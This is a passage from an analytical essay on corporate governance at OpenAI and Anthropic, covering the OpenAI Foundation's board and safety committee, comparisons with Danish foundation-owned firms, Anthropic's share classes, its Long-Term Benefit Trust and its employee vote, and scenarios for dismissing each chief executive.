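The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem in two ways. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide that training. Within a year of the restructuring, a second director, in addition to Kolter, had to serve only on the foundation's board.

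OpenAI met that deadline about six weeks early. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, then founded a safety research nonprofit and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the structure's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a publicity move during an uproar over safety.

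The timing supports that suspicion, but the choice of Christiano does not. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A company that only wanted to meet the deadline could have moved one of its existing directors off the company's board. Picking someone less likely to resign in public protest would also have been safer for OpenAI's image.

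OpenAI's other recent appointees came from business. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY had joined both boards. Their companies are prominent OpenAI customers, as Not For Private Gain notes. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's board decide which directors qualify. Altman is the only company employee on that board, so it easily meets the requirement under a narrow definition of independence.

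### Staffing, disclosure and OpenAI's replies

In September 2026, nearly a year after the restructuring, the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the agreements. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met and three as potentially broken. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition found no clear breach, even though it had opposed the restructuring from the start. The eight "presumably met" ratings suggest that outsiders often cannot tell whether a commitment has been met.

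One of the three possible breaches concerns staff. The coalition found no public sign that anyone works full-time for the foundation on overseeing the company. The foundation had hired grantmaking staff but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than critics think, but he did not mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

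The foundation could fix the shortage quickly if its directors wanted to. The California agreement obliges the company to provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Borrowed staff would still have careers at the company they were checking, so the SSC would probably also need a few people of its own.

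Not For Private Gain also argues that the foundation's warrant for more shares could bias the SSC towards speed. This worry seems overstated, because the warrant's payout depends on the share price after 15 years, which a delay of a few months would hardly affect. The foundation's ordinary shares give it a more immediate interest in growth.

OpenAI has said little in reply. It did not respond when reporters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But it has addressed some of the criticism by appointing Christiano and by announcing, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings should help the public judge OpenAI's safety work, though they may not reveal what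 the SSC knew or decided.

The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by September 2026, shortly before the first anniversary of the restructuring on 28 October. The company could easily fill such a report with stories about useful products, but to answer its critics it would have to list the SSC's interventions, define what counts as a safety decision and explain how shared directors handle conflicts between their duties.

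### What Danish foundations can teach OpenAI

Foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for more than a century. J. C. Jacobsen, who founded the brewer Carlsberg, created a foundation in 1876 and left his brewery to it. Another foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs. Each foundation owns less than a third of its company's capital but has about three-quarters of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. Investors trade the remaining shares on the stock exchange.

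In 2004 Steen Thomsen, of Copenhagen Business School, and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed about as well as others, although economists might expect them to do badly because the people in control cannot keep the profits. Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn reported in 2018 that foundation-owned companies also survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Selection may explain some of this, because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already sound.

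Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also found that Danish companies earned more when they were more distant from the foundations that owned them, for instance through separate boards. They suggest that distance lets a foundation's directors think like owners instead of managers. This correlation is evidence against the idea that separate boards fragment governance, though it does not prove that OpenAI should stop sharing directors between its foundation and its company.

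Novo Nordisk also shows that a foundation can use its control over a company. In October 2025, the month of OpenAI's restructuring, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other independent directors said they would leave after the foundation demanded a broader renewal of the board. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then took over as chair of the company. The company had been losing ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs, so the foundation was pressing for better business results.

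The comparison between OpenAI and Danish foundation-owned companies is weakest on the foundation's aims. A Danish foundation usually wants its company to last and prosper, so survival and profit are fair measures of its success. OpenAI's foundation may have to hold its company back, and the 2018 charter might even require the company to stop competing and help a rival. Studies of foundation-owned breweries and drug makers don't show whether a foundation would do that.

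OpenAI also needs far more outside capital than Danish foundation-owned companies, which often grow slowly out of their own profits. When Carlsberg wanted to make a very large acquisition, its foundation changed its rules in 2007 so that it could own less than half of the capital while keeping most of the votes. OpenAI's foundation has already had to accept dilution. OpenAI might also lose much of what makes it valuable if its best staff left, whereas Carlsberg would still have its breweries and brands.

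### Dismissing the chief executive today

If some directors concluded in 2027 that Altman had misled them about a safety test, the simplest way to dismiss him would be a vote of the company's board. Five of its nine members, who include Altman, would have to agree if everyone voted and a simple majority decided.

If the vote failed, the foundation's board could replace the directors who had blocked it with others who would dismiss Altman. This would take six of the foundation board's 11 votes. Nine of the 11 directors sit on both boards, so this route would succeed only if exactly four of those nine favoured dismissal and both Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the foundation's board, joined them. Before Christiano's appointment, it could not have succeeded. The table shows how the number of foundation-only directors affects this route, assuming that they all favour dismissal and the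 nine shared directors stay.

| Directors on the foundation's board alone | Size of the foundation's board | Votes needed | Shared directors who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 0 |

The votes to dismiss Altman again would be hard to find. Adam D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that dismissed him, and the others joined after seeing what happened to that board. The Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model, though it cannot dismiss anyone. Staff would dislike a delay, but they would have much less reason to leave together than if the board removed their chief executive. For a board worried about safety, the committee's power to halt a release is probably the most useful change since 2023.

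Most of the pressures that defeated the old board would still apply if the current board dismissed the chief executive. Researchers can still move to a competitor within days. Their shares are worth far more, because OpenAI's valuation is about ten times its valuation in the 2023 tender offer. Staff sold some of those shares in the August buyback, so they have a little less to lose from a crisis. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, but it remains a very large shareholder and could again offer people jobs. Directors still learn most of what they know from executives, although Christiano can judge technical evidence better than most.

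The directors would have one source of support that they lacked in 2023, when no public official had a formal agreement with OpenAI about its safety decisions. The board could tell staff and investors that it was not allowed to consider their financial interests, and the attorneys general might back it. That argument works only if dismissing Altman counts as a safety decision, so the directors would need a documented safety failure, and a general loss of trust would not be enough.

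New shares issued in a public listing, which Dina reports could come in 2027, would dilute both the foundation and Microsoft. If each fell to 15%, the other shareholders would hold 70% of the votes, enough to remove directors even if both objected. Suing the board would also become much cheaper, as it did at Anthropic. The foundation could keep its power to appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this power and the SSC's contractual rights would survive.

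Listing would also force OpenAI to disclose more. Its prospectus would have to describe the rights attached to the Class N shares and probably the SSC's powers. After a lock-up, staff could sell their shares on the open market, so dismissing the chief executive could no longer cancel their only chance to sell, though it could lower the share price within minutes. Federal rules would require OpenAI to report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but would not require the board to explain it.

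## Anthropic's board: a trust, the founders and an employee vote

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the company's seven directors but do not sit on the board themselves, whereas OpenAI's foundation shares nine directors with the company it controls. Anthropic's co-founders in effect choose the other three directors. Staff can make the final decision on one of the trust's four seats. Because the founders need only one more seat for a majority, that decision could determine who controls the board.

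### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus divides money and votes among five classes of shares. In the table, "general vote" means the vote that fills three board seats and decides matters put to shareholders as a whole, such as a merger.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
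| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT, which has the only share | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% does not help them elect the trust's four directors, and the trust has no say on a merger through its share. Class A holders have little influence over either decision. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

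Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have slightly trailed them. This is weak evidence that founder control raises returns, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control.

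Similarly, a family trust elects most of the New York Times Company's directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. But that family owns part of the company and profits when it does well, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake.

Another block of Class N shares, equal to about 5% of the company, belongs to Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which can use it for charitable gifts or to support the mission in other ways. Lichtenberg puts the block at 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Class N shares have no votes, so the block gives whoever runs the fund no say over the board.

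### How the founders vote

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote, so any four can control the general vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so Class A holders decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders favour it by 70% to 30%. The Class F share then adds about 35 percentage points in favour and 15 against, and the proposal passes with 70% of the general vote.

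Seven members can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because six people can split evenly. The founders would still have some influence in a deadlock through their own Class A shares, about 240 million each. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

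The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, it keeps 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. If only three founders remain and a simple majority of them still decides, two people could control the general vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

After the lapse, Class A holders would fill the three seats outside the trust's control. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers.

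Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the listing price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so the seven pledges together come to about $112 billion. Founders who rely on ordinary shares for control lose votes when they give shares away, but by Lichtenberg's account Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say. Ordinary shares would not have given them control, since Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

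If the founders keep their pledges, they have less reason to use their control to enrich themselves. They would also lose less money from bad decisions, which weakens a protection that outside shareholders usually have.

### What the trust can do

The Class T share has no expiry date. It lets the trust choose directors, but under the prospectus the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees can advise the company but cannot stop a release themselves. The directors they elect could vote to stop one, but those directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions.

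Shortly before Anthropic's listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined its charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found that the company had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, but not a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, therefore probably overstates the trust's power in describing it as able to block important decisions.

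Zinner reports that trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. They must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before choosing someone. Short terms make it easy to drop an ineffective trustee, but they also make it easy to drop one whom the other trustees find difficult.

### The trust's record since 2023

Anthropic created the Class T shares in 2023 and gave the trust its powers in stages. Under the plan described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passing or the company reaching certain milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

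The table shows how the trust's majority arrived and then disappeared.

| Date | Change to the board |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent, becomes the trust's first director |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins |
| February 2026 | The trust gains the right to elect four of seven directors, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins |
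| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins, giving the trust's directors a majority |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns, leaving three directors from the trust and three others |

Anthropic met its four-year deadline, but the trust's directors soon lost their majority. In October, loops reported that the trust had still not filled Kreps's seat. Five months is a long time to leave the deciding seat empty, though the trustees may have had trouble finding someone suitable, since few people with the right experience have no conflicts with an AI company.

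The trust has also been slow to replace its members. Its original trustees included two people with expertise in AI risk: Paul Christiano, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND. Both had left by the end of May 2024, and nobody had replaced them, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. With their departure, the trust lost the members best able to judge technical evidence.

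By October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original five. The other three were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge whose appointment Anthropic had announced, was no longer a trustee by then.

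Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, which seems right given who is on it. Trustees mainly choose directors, which requires good judgement about people, and they can ask experts for help. But trustees who cannot assess a dangerous test result must rely on someone else to explain it, and that person may well work for Anthropic. Christiano, who could assess such a result, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

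### The secret agreement

For about three years, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large that majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that this might leave the trust with little real power. Amazon and Google had no votes, so a smaller group of shareholders could form the required majority.

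AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found part of the answer in an earlier version of the company's charter, which gave shareholders two ways to remove the trust. One required a combination of approvals that included 75% of most of the voting preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy. The other required 85% of all voting shares apart from the trust's. Anyone with slightly more than 15% of those votes could block the second route, so the trust was harder to remove than its critics had feared.

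But the trust agreement could contain rules that were not in the charter. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and had concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

Rijo reports that Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Until then, Anthropic had asked the public to trust a safeguard without showing how shareholders could remove it. Publication largely answered the complaint about secrecy, but it came after investors had put $141 billion into the company.

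### How the employee vote works

One of the trust's four seats carries an extra approval requirement, according to Zinner. Press reports describe the procedure as follows:

1. The trust chooses someone for the designated seat, or decides to remove that director without cause, meaning without having to show serious misconduct.
2. The board's Nominating and Governance Committee accepts the decision or refuses it.
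3. If the committee refuses, the matter goes to the employees who hold Class E shares.

Employees settle disagreements between the trust and the committee, but they do not propose candidates or start the process. This fits an earlier report in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) that staff would have tie-breaking votes on some issues. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor.

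Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company". According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power has therefore allowed a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's choices, though she would need enough support from the other members to refuse one.

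Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can overrule the trust, but under the reported procedure they could do so only over the designated seat, and only if the committee took the founders' side. They could block the trust's candidate but not install their own. Blocking one candidate can still deny the trust a majority, because the founders and the trust each control three other seats. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which may mean that staff also vote on changes to some of the rules. If so, the founders and staff could have broader power over the trust.

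### Replacing a director whom management supports

If the trust thinks a director is too willing to approve risky releases but the founders want that director to stay, whether the director stays depends on which seat they hold.

| Director's seat | Who can remove the director without cause | Can management prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three that the general vote fills | The founders, through Class F | Yes, because the trust has no vote |
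| One of the trust's three ordinary seats | The trust | No |
| The trust's designated seat | The trust, unless the committee refuses and staff side with it | Yes, with the committee and staff on its side |

To replace the director in the designated seat, the trust might have to win two staff votes, one to remove the director and another to appoint a successor. If staff approved the removal but rejected the successor, the seat would be empty and the board could split three to three. The trust could keep proposing candidates, but it would have no majority while the seat was empty.

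The trust could avoid the first vote by showing cause, but in Delaware cause generally means misconduct or serious neglect. A director who has only been too relaxed about AI risk is unlikely to meet that standard.

Management would probably start the campaign with an advantage, since many employees may never have met a trustee. Executives also influence promotions, so staff may doubt that it is safe to oppose them openly, even if the ballot is secret. But the trustees have no shares or jobs at the company to protect, and staff who joined because of AI safety might find them easier to believe.

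### Dismissing the chief executive

Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. If all seven directors vote, four votes are enough, so the trust's four directors could dismiss him over the founders' objections. The table shows the case where the three directors outside the trust's control, including Amodei, all vote against dismissal.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
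|---|---|---|---|
| All seats are full and the trust's four directors agree | 4 | 3 | Amodei loses the job |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | Amodei stays |
| The designated director supports Amodei | 3 | 4 | Amodei stays |

In the last case, the trust could try to replace the designated director with someone who favoured dismissal. If the committee refused, the staff would vote on the replacement, and they would surely realise that they were voting on their chief executive's future. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to get that much influence.

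Before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to loops. It is unclear whether the new charter keeps this rule. The rule would not affect a vote on Amodei's dismissal, because he would have an obvious conflict of interest and a tied motion fails anyway.

The tie-break matters much more for other decisions. While Kreps's seat was empty, the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, could have used the tie-break to outvote the trust's three directors, for example to approve a release that those three opposed. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the trust could have removed the possibility by filling the seat.

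Amodei would still have influence if the board dismissed him as chief executive. He would keep his board seat unless the founders voted him out, because a board cannot normally remove a director whom shareholders elected. The founders could not use Class F to reinstate him as chief executive, but they could block a merger or any other plan that needed a general vote. Charter amendments normally need approval from both the board and shareholders, so the founders could not rewrite the trust's powers alone, and a long stalemate would be quite possible.

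The trust's directors would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's old board, which is that researchers could leave. The formal staff vote might help a cautious board, because if staff had just supported the trust over the designated director, the board would have good reason to think that most would accept a new chief executive. OpenAI's directors learned what their staff thought only after dismissing Altman. But the procedure applies to one seat, and the board cannot call a staff vote whenever it wants to know what staff think.

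### Too much power in a few hands

Popular AI argues that Anthropic's structure lets a small group make judgements about safety and acceptable uses that may shape its model Claude for years. The trust only partly answers this objection. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen their successors ever since. They must also give advance notice of each appointment to a committee that includes a founder, so management can lobby against a candidate it dislikes.

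Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that trustees without a financial interest can balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. This is a good reason not to let investors choose the directors, since investors would collect most of the profit from a risky release while the public bore much of the danger. Anthropic's prospectus defends the founders' votes by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise replies that public shareholders have to take this on faith.

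There is a reasonable case for giving both the trust and the founders a say over the board. A trust alone might choose directors who understood too little about AI, and founders alone would have nobody to restrain them. The founders can also use their 50.1% to defeat an activist investor who wants faster releases. But this helps the mission only while the founders are right about what it requires. The trust exists largely because they might be wrong, so giving them influence over its deciding seat weakens it in the cases where it would be most useful.

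Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) commits the company to reporting on its progress every year, although Delaware law requires a report only every two years. The report ends with a commentary from the trust. If the trustees criticised a specific company decision in one of these commentaries, that would be good evidence that they are independent. The trust could also hire its own staff, or have at least one full-time trustee who regularly talked to employees and outside experts. A more drastic step would be to choose directors without consulting management, but the trustees might then pick people who could not work with the rest of the board.

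### Why employee control can be expensive

Henry Hansmann, the legal scholar who studied Danish foundations, offers a way to judge the employee vote. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) he asked why investors, rather than workers, customers or suppliers, own most large companies. A company may exploit a group that deals with it only through contracts, but a group that owns the company has to supervise the managers, agree on decisions and bear the risk of losses.

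Hansmann argued that the best owner of a company is the group for which O + C is lowest, where O is the cost of ownership to that group and C is the total cost of contracts to all the other groups. He argued that ownership tends to go to this group. Workers rarely own large firms, although they might gain a lot from doing so. Changing jobs is hard for them, which makes C high when somebody else owns the company.

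Hansmann's main explanation is that workers often want different things, which makes O high. Investors in the same class of shares mostly want the same thing, a higher return, but a pilot and a baggage handler may disagree about pay, working hours and which routes to close. Employee ownership works best where the owners do similar jobs, as partners in a law firm do. United Airlines tried it on a large scale in 1994, when employees took a 55% stake in return for lower pay. Flight attendants stayed out of the deal, and the groups that joined continued to quarrel over pay. The airline went bankrupt in 2002, though the fall in air travel after the attacks of September 2001 was a major cause.

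Anthropic's staff have much in common, but their interests differ in ways that matter for a vote about the board. Their financial stakes depend heavily on when they joined, and a safety researcher and a sales manager may disagree about how much revenue to give up for a delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 employees vote on replacing the designated director with a more cautious one. Three thousand expect to lose $100,000 each because the share price would fall. The other 2,000 think the change would reduce a serious danger, and each would give up $400,000 to get it. The trust loses by 3,000 votes to 2,000, although supporters value the change at $800 million in total and opponents would lose only $300 million. A vote counts how many people are on each side but not how much they care, which would matter much less if everyone's interests were similar.

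The costs should still be lower at Anthropic than at a company that its employees own outright. Staff vote only when the trust and the committee disagree about one seat, and they don't use Class E to set pay or divide profits, the subjects employee-owners are most likely to fight over. Because staff can only approve or reject one decision, they also avoid a problem that Hansmann describes in groups with varied interests, where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no choice settles the matter.

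A bigger worry is that staff might not have enough information to vote well. The trust might want to remove a director over their handling of a confidential safety test. If it explained this to thousands of employees, the details would probably leak, but without an explanation, staff would have to choose between two groups without being able to check either properly. They might reasonably vote for whoever they already trusted, often the founders.
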